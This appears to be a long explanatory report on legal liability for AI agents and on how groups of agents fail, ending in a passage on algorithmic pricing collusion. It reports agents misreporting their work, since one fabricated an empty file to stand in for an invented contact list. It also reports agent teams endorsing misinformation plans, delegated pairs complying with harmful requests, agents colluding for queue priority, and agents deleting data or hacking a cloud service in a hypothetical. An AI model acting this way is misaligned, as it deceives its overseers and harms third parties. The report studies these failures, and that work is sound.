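|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2 | $5 | Yes |
| Reviewers catch only 30% of harmful actions | $2 | $1.50 | No |
| Waiting costs the business another $4 | $6 | $5 | No |
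| The agent makes the same mistake five times before anyone notices | $2 | $25 | Yes |
| The agent improves, and the risk falls to 1 in 50,000 | $2 | $1 | No |

A company can require approval for some of an agent's actions and not others. Suppose one action in every 100 is a deletion, a payment or a publication, and these carry 90% of the risk. Over 100 actions, checking the one dangerous action costs $2 and prevents $450 of expected loss. Checking the other 99 costs $198 and prevents only $50. A careful company would therefore check only the dangerous action. Yao proposes much the same thing, and notes that some coding tools already ask before they edit files or run commands. He wants agents to ask before legally important steps too, such as promising money or making factual claims about someone.

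The last row of the table shows a limit of negligence law. Once the risk falls to 1 in 50,000, a company can reasonably drop the approval step. If its agent takes a million actions a year, the company saves $2 million, while the agent causes about 20 losses of $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. The victims could not win a negligence claim based on the missing approval. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them, but it would probably still drop the step because it would save more than it paid out. Someone who used a tool 300 times a year with the same error rate would have less than a 1% chance of causing even one such loss that year.

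## Who answers when agents pass work to other companies' agents?

Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to cut the heating bill of an empty building. It acts as the orchestrating agent and finds a second company's agent to draw up a heating schedule. That agent finds a third company's agent to operate the thermostats. The orchestrating agent tells the scheduling agent that the building is empty but not that its pipes can freeze. The scheduling agent therefore plans no heating, and the thermostat agent carries out the plan. During a frost a pipe bursts, and the water does $100,000 of damage to the house next door.

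The landlord picked the first company's agent but had never heard of the other two companies. Nobody at the three companies knew their agents were working together. It is hard to say which of them the neighbour should sue.

Anita Srinivasan, then a master's student in law, argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website in June 2026 that liability rules for AI agents do not fit chains like this one. In her account, the rules assume one AI system, a developer the victim can identify, and a person who authorised the system to act. An orchestrating agent that picks its partners while running breaks these assumptions, because no person chose the combination.

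One of Srinivasan's examples is California's AB 316, which stops a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. She says the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording seems wide enough to cover all three, since it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The bigger gap is that each company can still blame the others. The thermostat company, for example, could argue that the scheduling company's plan was wrong.

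### More agents or more companies?

Liability can be hard to divide even when there is only one agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, and *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions. The group imagined a user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents.

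Different companies supplied the assistant's underlying model, the software that lets it use a browser, and the finished product. The group thought all of them might have taken reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says responsibility may also fall on a cloud provider or a company that customised the agent.

But the company that built Alice's assistant chose its model and browser tool, accepted their suppliers' terms and could test them together, while nobody did this for the three heating agents.

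Gabison and Xian distinguish "inherent" liability problems, which can arise with a single agent, from "emergent" ones, which require several. The inherent problems include vague instructions, inconsistent behavior and poor supervision. A landlord who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, even if no other agent is involved. If that agent then picks another, Gabison and Xian think the landlord is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision than negligent selection, because the landlord did not choose the second agent.

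Their emergent problems include agents influencing one another, faults spreading down the chain, and the principal losing some control over the agents at the far end. Anyone whose builder has hired subcontractors will recognize the loss of control. The more distinctive problem is that an exchange between agents can cause harm even if none has malfunctioned. Reid and colleagues say that with one agent, finding the cause of an outcome is mostly a matter of record keeping, but with several there may be no single point of failure.

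Gabison and Xian doubted in 2025 that systems of a hundred or more agents would soon be practical. The following year, about 1,200 agents used OpenAI's unsanctioned message board, but they all belonged to one company. Liability can be harder to sort out when a few agents belong to different companies than when more than a thousand belong to one.

### Who assembled the product?

Under product liability law, a company that supplies a sound part is generally not liable if the finished product is defective. It can be liable, however, if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration caused the defect. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted this rule, called the component parts doctrine, in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), noting that every court to consider it had done the same.

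Davis, a worker at a microwave oven factory, lost three fingers and half his thumb when a colleague restarted a line of metal presses. Each press had a light beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. But the layout placed a robot in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Komatsu made the presses, and another company, Orii, drew the layout to the factory owner's specifications. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because the presses themselves were not defective. Davis settled with Orii.

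Like one of Komatsu's presses, the thermostat agent worked properly as part of a bad arrangement, but no company designed this arrangement. Srinivasan asks whether a court would treat the orchestrating agent's developer as the assembler, even though the developer never specified the parts and the assembly happened autonomously.

There is a good argument that it should. According to the official commentary that the Tennessee court adopted, a supplier can participate substantially by helping to decide which component best suits the product. The developer built software to make that kind of decision. The argument is weaker for the thermostat agent, because the scheduling company's agent chose it. A court would also have to accept that three online services, connected for one job, were a product. And because the doctrine covers only harm to people or property, the neighbour could recover under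 it but a traveller who had only lost money could not.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is clearer. It makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to another company connecting that component to its product. A developer that lets its agent recruit any partner it finds has arguably consented in advance. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A thermostat agent might therefore be defective itself if it accepts any plan from another agent, even one that would be dangerous in a frost.

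### Is one company another's employer?

The orchestrating agent's developer would be vicariously liable only if the scheduling company were something like its employee. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the test of employment is control over how someone does the work, not just over the result.

The developer probably does not have that control. It has no say in how the scheduling company designs or runs its agent, and may not be able to see that agent's plan. The scheduling company looks more like an independent contractor, and the developer would not normally be liable for a contractor's wrongs. A company could therefore reduce its liability by passing risky work to agents it knows little about.

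Srinivasan objects that employer-style liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, and that the line of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies on their own. This objection may be too strong, because customers often let a builder choose an electrician they have never met, and the developer here deliberately gave its agent the ability to delegate.

Agency law has a rule for this kind of delegation. As Kolt explains, a person who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An agent can usually appoint one only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. If courts applied this rule to the companies, the orchestrating agent's developer would be responsible to the landlord for the scheduling company's work. That would be sensible, but the rule covers only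 what the developer owes the landlord, not what anyone owes the neighbour.

### Can the neighbour sue them all?

When several wrongdoers cause the same harm, courts can hold them all liable. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI causes harm.

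Yao notes that wrongdoers can also be liable together if they followed a common plan or one substantially assisted another's wrong. A common plan would be hard to prove between companies that had never heard of each other. The neighbour would probably have to show that each company was careless and contributed to the flood.

Srinivasan thinks tracing a harm to its cause is nearly impossible without a record of what the agents passed to one another, which most multi-agent systems do not provide. Gabison and Xian are more hopeful because courts turn to joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes. This rule spares the victim from proving how much each company contributed. But to hold any company liable, the victim still has to prove that it did something wrong, and the missing record can make that difficult.

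### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose a court finds that the orchestrating agent's developer was 50% at fault, the scheduling company 30% and the thermostat company 20%. The developer is insolvent and can pay nothing. The landlord was careful, and we can ignore legal costs.

Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full $100,000 from either solvent company. If the court divides the developer's unpaid $50,000 in proportion to the other two companies' fault, the scheduling company pays $60,000 and the thermostat company pays $40,000, each twice its own share.

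Under several liability, the scheduling company pays $30,000 and the thermostat company $20,000. The neighbour recovers $50,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

Srinivasan also suggests a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. In a simple version, the developer would pay the whole loss and then recover what it could from the others. This would save the neighbour from investigating the chain, but if the developer were insolvent, it would pay nothing and the neighbour would have to claim against the other two companies.

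If there are no logs, the neighbour may still be able to prove that all three companies were careless, for example because none of them had tested its agent for frost. The neighbour would then still recover $100,000 under joint and several liability. Under several liability, a court might split the blame equally, and each solvent company would pay $33,333. If nobody can show which companies were careless, the neighbour recovers nothing under either rule.

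| What the neighbour recovers | Shares proved | All careless, shares unknown | Nobody can show who was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Several liability | $50,000 | $66,667 if split equally | $0 |
| Presumption alone, developer insolvent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption alone, developer solvent | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 unless the developer rebuts it |

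The choice between joint liability and several liability matters much more when one of the three companies is insolvent or the neighbour can't find it. If all three can be found and can pay, and their shares add up to 100%, the neighbour recovers everything under either rule, but several liability requires a claim against each company.

If logs are missing and the loss is split equally, the thermostat company pays $33,333 instead of $20,000, so it has a reason to keep records. A solvent developer would pay $33,333 instead of $50,000, so it would be better off without them. The presumption gives the developer a reason to keep records, because it would need them to defend itself or recover money from the others.

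*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* proposes joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, even in states that generally use several liability. It cites Nevada's existing exception for spills of hazardous substances. Joint and several liability would protect victims if one company is insolvent, but it could make a small company pay for a much larger company's mistake. According to the study, the proposal might slow the deployment of AI, and it would not help when jurors shift blame from the AI system to the victim alone, which happened in 24% of the study's records.

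Gabison and Xian point out that making only the orchestrating agent's developer liable gives the makers of the other agents no incentive to improve them. IMDA's group discussed a compromise in which several companies share strict liability and one of them compensates the victim first. If lawmakers chose that company partly for its ability to pay, as the group suggested, the neighbour would be less likely to depend on an insolvent developer for compensation.

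### Familiar problems

Many lawyers think existing law can handle such cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special liability rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Most of IMDA's group thought the common law could similarly handle many cases, but expected victims to have serious difficulty proving their claims. Some members thought courts could manage this difficulty as they do in other complex disputes, while others thought AI agents would be far harder to investigate.

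In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the law needs only targeted changes. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where it can be unclear whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

Courts have also helped victims who could not tell which of several people had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which of them had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each shooter to show that he was not responsible. That decision would help the neighbour only if all the companies had been careless.

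*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is closer. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The same court let him rely on an inference of negligence against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, so they had to explain what had happened. But he knew who they were, and they had worked together in one hospital, whereas the neighbour might never learn that the thermostat company was involved.

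Product liability law also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can identify the defect. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* recommends bringing a similar doctrine into negligence law for AI models. This would help most when the victim knows which system failed, but a flood shows only that something went wrong in the chain of agents, not which agent was at fault.

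Even if the neighbour can trace all three agents, the companies that made the agents' models may not be liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the UK taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. That could matter a great deal if the model developer is the only company with enough money to pay compensation.

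### Contracts and insurance

Companies can avoid many disputes by deciding in advance who will bear a loss. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that companies should allocate responsibility explicitly rather than leave courts to work it out after something goes wrong. For example, the scheduling company could promise to reimburse the orchestrating agent's developer for any damage its plans cause.

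IMDA's group agreed that contracts are an efficient way to do this, but noted two limits. A contract normally binds only the companies that made it, so it cannot reduce what they owe the neighbour, and the neighbour usually cannot enforce it. Powerful companies can also use their terms to shift risk to customers. The company behind Alice's assistant, for instance, says that users remain responsible for whatever the agent does.

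The three heating companies may have no contract at all, but their agents could form one by accepting terms when they hand over work, since US law already lets programs form contracts. A platform could also refuse to connect an agent unless its company had agreed to standard rules on sharing losses. Payment-card networks set similar rules for how banks and shops bear the cost of disputed payments.

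Insurance would probably help the neighbour more quickly. A home insurer could pay for the repairs and then try to recover the money from the companies. The insurer would face the same missing records, but it could absorb a failed claim more easily than one household could. The companies may find liability insurance harder to arrange, because an insurer that covers the orchestrating agent has to price the risk of partners nobody has chosen yet. IMDA's group left insurance for later study.

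### What remains difficult

No human chooses the company that receives the work, but this difficulty is the easiest to answer for the first handover. The orchestrating agent's developer decided to let the agent choose its partners, and could have limited the choice to companies the developer had checked. A court can judge whether that decision was reasonable, just as it can judge a builder's choice of electrician.

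Holding the developer responsible becomes harder further down the chain. IMDA's group mentioned limiting strict liability to companies one or two steps away. With a one-step limit, the developer might answer for the scheduling company but not for the thermostat company. Such a limit would make the developer's risk more predictable but would also reward companies for adding links to the chain.

Missing records are a bigger obstacle. When a single company runs an agent, the victim knows whom to sue even if the company keeps no logs, but when work passes through several companies, one missing log can leave the victim unable to identify the next company, or let each known company blame the others. The EU directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence doesn't help a victim who can't identify the company. Srinivasan therefore wants mandatory records of each handover and a way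 to trace each agent to its developer.

The lack of a contract matters mainly to the companies, which are left to argue in court over their contributions. The neighbour is worst off if the developer is insolvent, the records are missing and the other companies are unknown.

Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on how to divide a loss between companies whose agents chose one another. Neither Srinivasan nor IMDA cites such a decision. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few cases in this wider area have reached the courts.

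The closest decision IMDA discusses is *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over mispriced cryptocurrency trades. A dissenting judge would have looked beyond the programmer's knowledge and asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a mistake. Software made the trades without anyone approving them, but the case was much simpler than the flooded house. It was a contract dispute about deterministic programs, the two companies knew each other, and the exchange had a record of every trade.

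## Do groups of agents fail in ways that single agents do not?

It is hard to decide which company should pay for the burst pipe in the heating example, but a single AI agent that controlled the thermostats and overlooked the frost would have flooded the same house. The case for separate governance would be stronger if groups of agents also caused kinds of harm that a single agent could not, or much more harm than a single agent would.

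Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, told their government in August 2026 that groups of agents fail in ways that single agents do not. They gave three reasons for governing a system of agents as a whole. Some failures occur only when agents interact. Some cannot be attributed to individual agents, because each one acted reasonably and their combined actions caused the failure. And one agent's error can spread to the others and grow.

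An error spread from one agent to others in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents each spent more than eight hours searching over four days, while people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

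Inventing facts is a familiar failure of single agents. The group made it worse by producing what looked like independent confirmation.

The institute had made the general point a year earlier in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls them all.

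### Long chains and identical copies

Suppose a task goes through five hand-offs between agents, and each hand-off independently has a 95% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one task in four fails.

This is an ordinary supply-chain problem. Five couriers with the same error rate would lose just as many parcels, and a single agent that took five steps would fail just as often. The usual remedies are to shorten the chain or check the work between steps. If a check at each hand-off caught and corrected half of the errors, the success rate would rise to about 88%.

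But agents may not be good at such checks. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the company can expect about 10 a day, and will see more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. But if the agents are all copies with the same flaw, and something triggers that flaw on one day in 100, the company will typically go months without a failure and then have 1,000 at once. Staff who can fix 20 failures a day would cope well with the independent failures but not with 1,000 at once, even though the average is 10 a day in both cases.

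Reid and colleagues say, correctly, that this kind of failure has no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees, but it does have one in ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A thousand copies of an agent working on separate tasks could likewise all fail on the same day because of a shared flaw, without exchanging a message. The problem therefore comes from having many identical agents, not from their interaction.

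Mixing different models may help less than a company would hope. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random from four options, they would have matched only a third of the time. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore expect the second to miss some of the first's mistakes.

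### What counts as a group failure?

A group of agents can fail for reasons unrelated to being a group. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes risks that arise between agents from risks that come from one agent's access to tools and memory. The deletion of PocketOS's database was clearly the second kind, and would have been even if the company had used more agents.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It draws finer distinctions between failures, based on what would happen to each one if the agents no longer interacted.

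| Role of interaction | Without interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is much the same | One agent in a group books a flight that does not exist |
| Amplified | The failure is possible, but rarer or less harmful | The invented contact list in AI Village |
| Created by combination | The failure disappears | Several harmless pieces of text become a harmful instruction when agents put them together |
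| Defined by a relationship | The failure makes no sense | Agents collude |

To tell whether a group inherited a failure from its members or amplified it, researchers have to give the same task to a single agent. A single agent cannot collude, so to study collusion they have to keep the group and change how its members relate to each other.

Much of the best-known research was not designed to compare groups of agents with single agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, mainly lists what could go wrong. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it identifies seven factors behind multi-agent risks, which include some hazards that do not arise when agents work alone. Such a list is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not measure how much worse a group performs than one agent.

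*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, draws on more data. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and sorts their failures into 14 kinds. These fall under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Reid and colleagues classify roughly a third of the failures as miscoordination between agents, such as when an agent withheld information or did not ask for clarification.

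Other failures on the list, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history, can happen to an agent working alone. The records all come from groups, so they cannot show whether a single agent would have done better. Even so, Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not fix every failure, because a badly organised group can fail no matter how capable its members are (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

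The groups that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that hold private information and may serve different principals. It lists several failures with no counterpart among the earlier 14, such as not discovering that another agent has an ability the team needs. A single agent can't fail in this way, but the likely result, an unfinished task, is hardly a new kind of harm.

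### The same model, alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents that have different roles. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same model 12 tasks in both setups.

Ten of the tasks asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based them on US enforcement cases, so each had a tempting solution that a regulator had alleged was illegal. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which it could get through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight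 times as much as sending them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, "ethics" meant following the standards that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. An AI system did this scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing how they were produced also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

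The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to leave out ethics, whereas a single agent handled the whole problem. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one of the news runs, an agent that had written a more balanced program itself approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

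Shen and colleagues used the same model for the team and the single consultant, told the single consultant which roles the team had, and asked it to simulate a discussion between them. But the team's agents also had separate instructions and narrower jobs, so the study measures the effect of organising agents into a team, not of interaction alone. A third set-up, in which specialists worked separately and a program combined their answers, would have helped to isolate the effect of interaction. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents, and the gap between the team and the single consultant did not depend strongly on how they arranged the agents.

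The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news task. The GPT models in the study had no general gap, but this is not reassuring for GPT-4.1, which already scored poorly on its own. So teams can behave worse than their members but do not always, and better training of individual models sometimes fixes the problem. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

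In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegation makes agents more willing to do harm. They gave each of six models 49 harmful requests. Each model worked first alone and then as a pair of copies, in which one could pass work to the other, which saw only the instruction it received. The table shows how many requests ended in full compliance.

| Model | Alone | As a pair |
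|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

The rise for DeepSeek looks large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, only the pairs worked under pressure, such as a tight deadline. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure for two of the models, DeepSeek's total fell from 38 to 23 and GPT-5's rose from 18 to 20. Both totals were still higher than when the models worked alone.

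Second, the totals for pairs count every instruction that the second agent carried out in full, even if the first agent had already removed the harmful part. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's first agent passed on a harmful instruction in 14 cases. The study's AI judge had therefore classed at least 9 of the 23 completed instructions as safe. When working alone, DeepSeek fully complied with 15 harmful requests, so it is not clear that delegation by itself made it more dangerous.

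By contrast, when Claude was tested in a pair, the first agent refused more often than Claude did alone and seldom passed on anything harmful. A pair can be safer than one agent because there are two chances to refuse.

Few experiments on groups of agents include a single agent for comparison. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that tested failures a single agent could also have, only 6 ran the test on a single agent. Of the 36 that tested failures with no meaningful single-agent version, 12 changed the relationship between the agents to see what difference it made.

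### Failures that need other agents

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments on groups of copies of one model. Each copy supports one of two opinions and can be influenced by how many others support each. For one pair of opinions, groups that began evenly split consistently settled on the same side, but groups that began with an imbalance could settle on the other, against the model's usual tendency.

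This design isolates the effect of interaction well because the copies are identical and only the opinions around them change. A single agent has no majority to follow. But the effect disappeared when the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B with the same two opinions. "Misalignment" here means only that a group departed from its usual preference, which may or may not be harmful.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 group failures. They kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom. In one simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay to secure a place in the queue. Two agents sometimes gave each other priority and left the rest waiting, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Similarly, sellers in another simulation drifted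 towards high prices.

In a third simulation, a moderator initially disagreed with the majority but gradually adopted its view. Huang and colleagues also found that groups coped well when instructions were very clear or very vague, but did worst when instructions were partly clear, because the agents' attempts to adapt conflicted with their assigned roles.

An agent can push other agents down a queue only if it is in a group. The moderator's change of mind is less specific to groups, because the weakness is in the individual model, although a group adds more voices to sway it. Reid and colleagues trace this kind of conformity to training that makes models agreeable to their users, and a single user can often talk a chatbot out of a correct answer.

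Some of the evidence for group failures comes from single agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may reveal one person's information to another, and cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private details about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect them. This can happen with only one agent if several people have different rights to the information, which fits their point that many group failures begin in a single agent.

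### Unruly swarms

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, think that making each model behave well is essential but not enough. They define an unruly swarm as a population of agents whose interactions produce behavior that "cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually", that is, by making each one act in accordance with human values. They argue that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole, and that aligned agents will in any case have to deal with unaligned ones.

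Bariach and Law compare the agents to 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and return with a full catch. The careful captains have lost a day's income, so fewer may turn back next time. Human societies have laws, fines and reputations to discourage people from ignoring such warnings, but Bariach and Law say that agents have nothing like this yet. They liken the agents' situation to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant strife because no common authority restrains them.

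The analogy gives good reason to worry about badly behaved agents, but it does not show that well-behaved agents can do harm together, because the whales would have been safe if all 100 boats had turned back. Shen and colleagues' study of teams of Claude agents is better evidence that they can, since nobody placed a reckless agent among them in the main experiment.

The competition that Bariach and Law describe could also change a population without changing any agent in it. Suppose 10% of the agents in a market are reckless, and customers switch to them because these agents get more done. If the ratio of reckless to careful agents grows by 10% a month, half of the agents will be reckless in just under two years. But customers and companies choose the agents, and they are subject to laws and fines, much as boat owners are bound by fishing quotas. The comparison with a state of nature is therefore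 most convincing for agents whose owners nobody can trace.

### How much of this happens in practice?

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, among others, and the study thanks ten of them by name. The companies mainly used agents in two ways. Some gave their staff agents for coding, research or scheduling, where people or programs could check the results. Others let agents deal with the public, but only in narrow roles such as extracting information from documents.

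Outside coding, companies rarely linked their agents on purpose, though agents serving different employees could interact by accident through a shared document or calendar. Reid and colleagues expected startups to find uses for highly autonomous agents sooner, but most of the startups they knew of were selling narrow agents.

Ten people can't represent the whole economy, and Reid and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving field. But if most companies don't link their agents together, most of the failures researchers have produced in groups of agents cannot yet be common at work.

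Nearly all the evidence that interaction itself causes failures comes from simulations and other tests, including every comparison between single agents and teams described here and the experiments on conformity and queues. Many of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed use artificial tasks with fixed roles, and ten use negotiation or games of deception. Such tests can establish that a failure is possible and sometimes what causes it, but not how often it happens. Reid and colleagues say that current tests simplify real systems so much that what researchers evaluate differs widely from what happens once a company deploys the agents.

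There is little evidence from outside simulations. AI Village uses real computers and email, but it is an experiment. The Hugging Face attack did real damage, but it began in a test, and there is no comparison with agents working alone.

The lack of other cases does not show that groups rarely fail. Companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes, and the main incident databases record harm only after it becomes public. Reid and colleagues mention two well-known failures, in which one agent deleted a researcher's emails and another deleted a company's live database. Each seems to have involved a single agent, as we would expect if few companies link their agents.

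Tests also provide little evidence about agents that meet as strangers. In 42 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues examined, the group's members were fixed from the start. In the other two, agents could create new agents, but under a single administrator. None of the 44 would reproduce the heating example, in which the agents found each other during the job.

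## What does pricing software show about harm that nobody agreed to?

Pricing is the best-studied case in which separate automated systems can harm the public without anyone telling them to. Economists have tested pricing programs against each other for years. They also have evidence from real petrol stations, including a comparison between one business using the software and several using it. Most research on groups of AI agents lacks that comparison.

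### Why two sellers gain from high prices

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets a high or a low price every morning. The table shows their daily profits.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A earns $1,000, B earns $1,000 | A earns $200, B earns $1,400 |
| **A charges the low price** | A earns $1,400, B earns $200 | A earns $500, B earns $500 |

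If the stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged. Both would charge it and earn $500, and drivers would get cheap petrol.

But the stations compete every day. If both start with high prices and A undercuts B, A earns an extra $400 that day. If B responds with a low price the next day, A can earn at most $500 instead of $1,000, so even one day of retaliation costs A more than it gained. If each station expects the other to respond like this, both keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

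Software can make undercutting even less attractive. If B's program detects the cut within minutes and matches it, A wins hardly any extra customers. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models in simulated markets, similarly argues that automated repricing lets sellers monitor rivals and retaliate at machine speed.

This doesn't require much autonomy. Both managers could install a simple program that always matches the other station's price, and neither would gain by cutting prices. The harm depends on having two sellers, while autonomy affects whether a person chose the strategy. A manager who installed a price-matching rule knows what it does, but a program that learns for itself may end up with a similar strategy that no manager wrote or knows about.

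### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which had two simple learning programs compete in a simulated market, with 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude or told them how customers would respond to prices.

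The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one kept a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that made 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score for the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the new situation)

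Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old score and the best score in the new situation are both 100, and the program has just earned 10. The new score is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 95), which is 100.75. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest scores.

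The pricing programs nearly always settled on prices above the competitive level. Across the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs captured 70–90% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. The figure was 85% in their main example, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program might charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price by about 13% in the next round. Prices usually returned to their starting level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

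They also removed the conditions that make retaliation work. Programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profit. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices up. It also makes the result more worrying, because a company would soon replace a program that lost money by overcharging by mistake, but has no reason to replace one that overcharges profitably.

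The experiment's weakness is that the programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to complete that many. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, but few businesses would let a program experiment with random prices for even a fraction of that time.

### One petrol station or both

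The evidence from real markets comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

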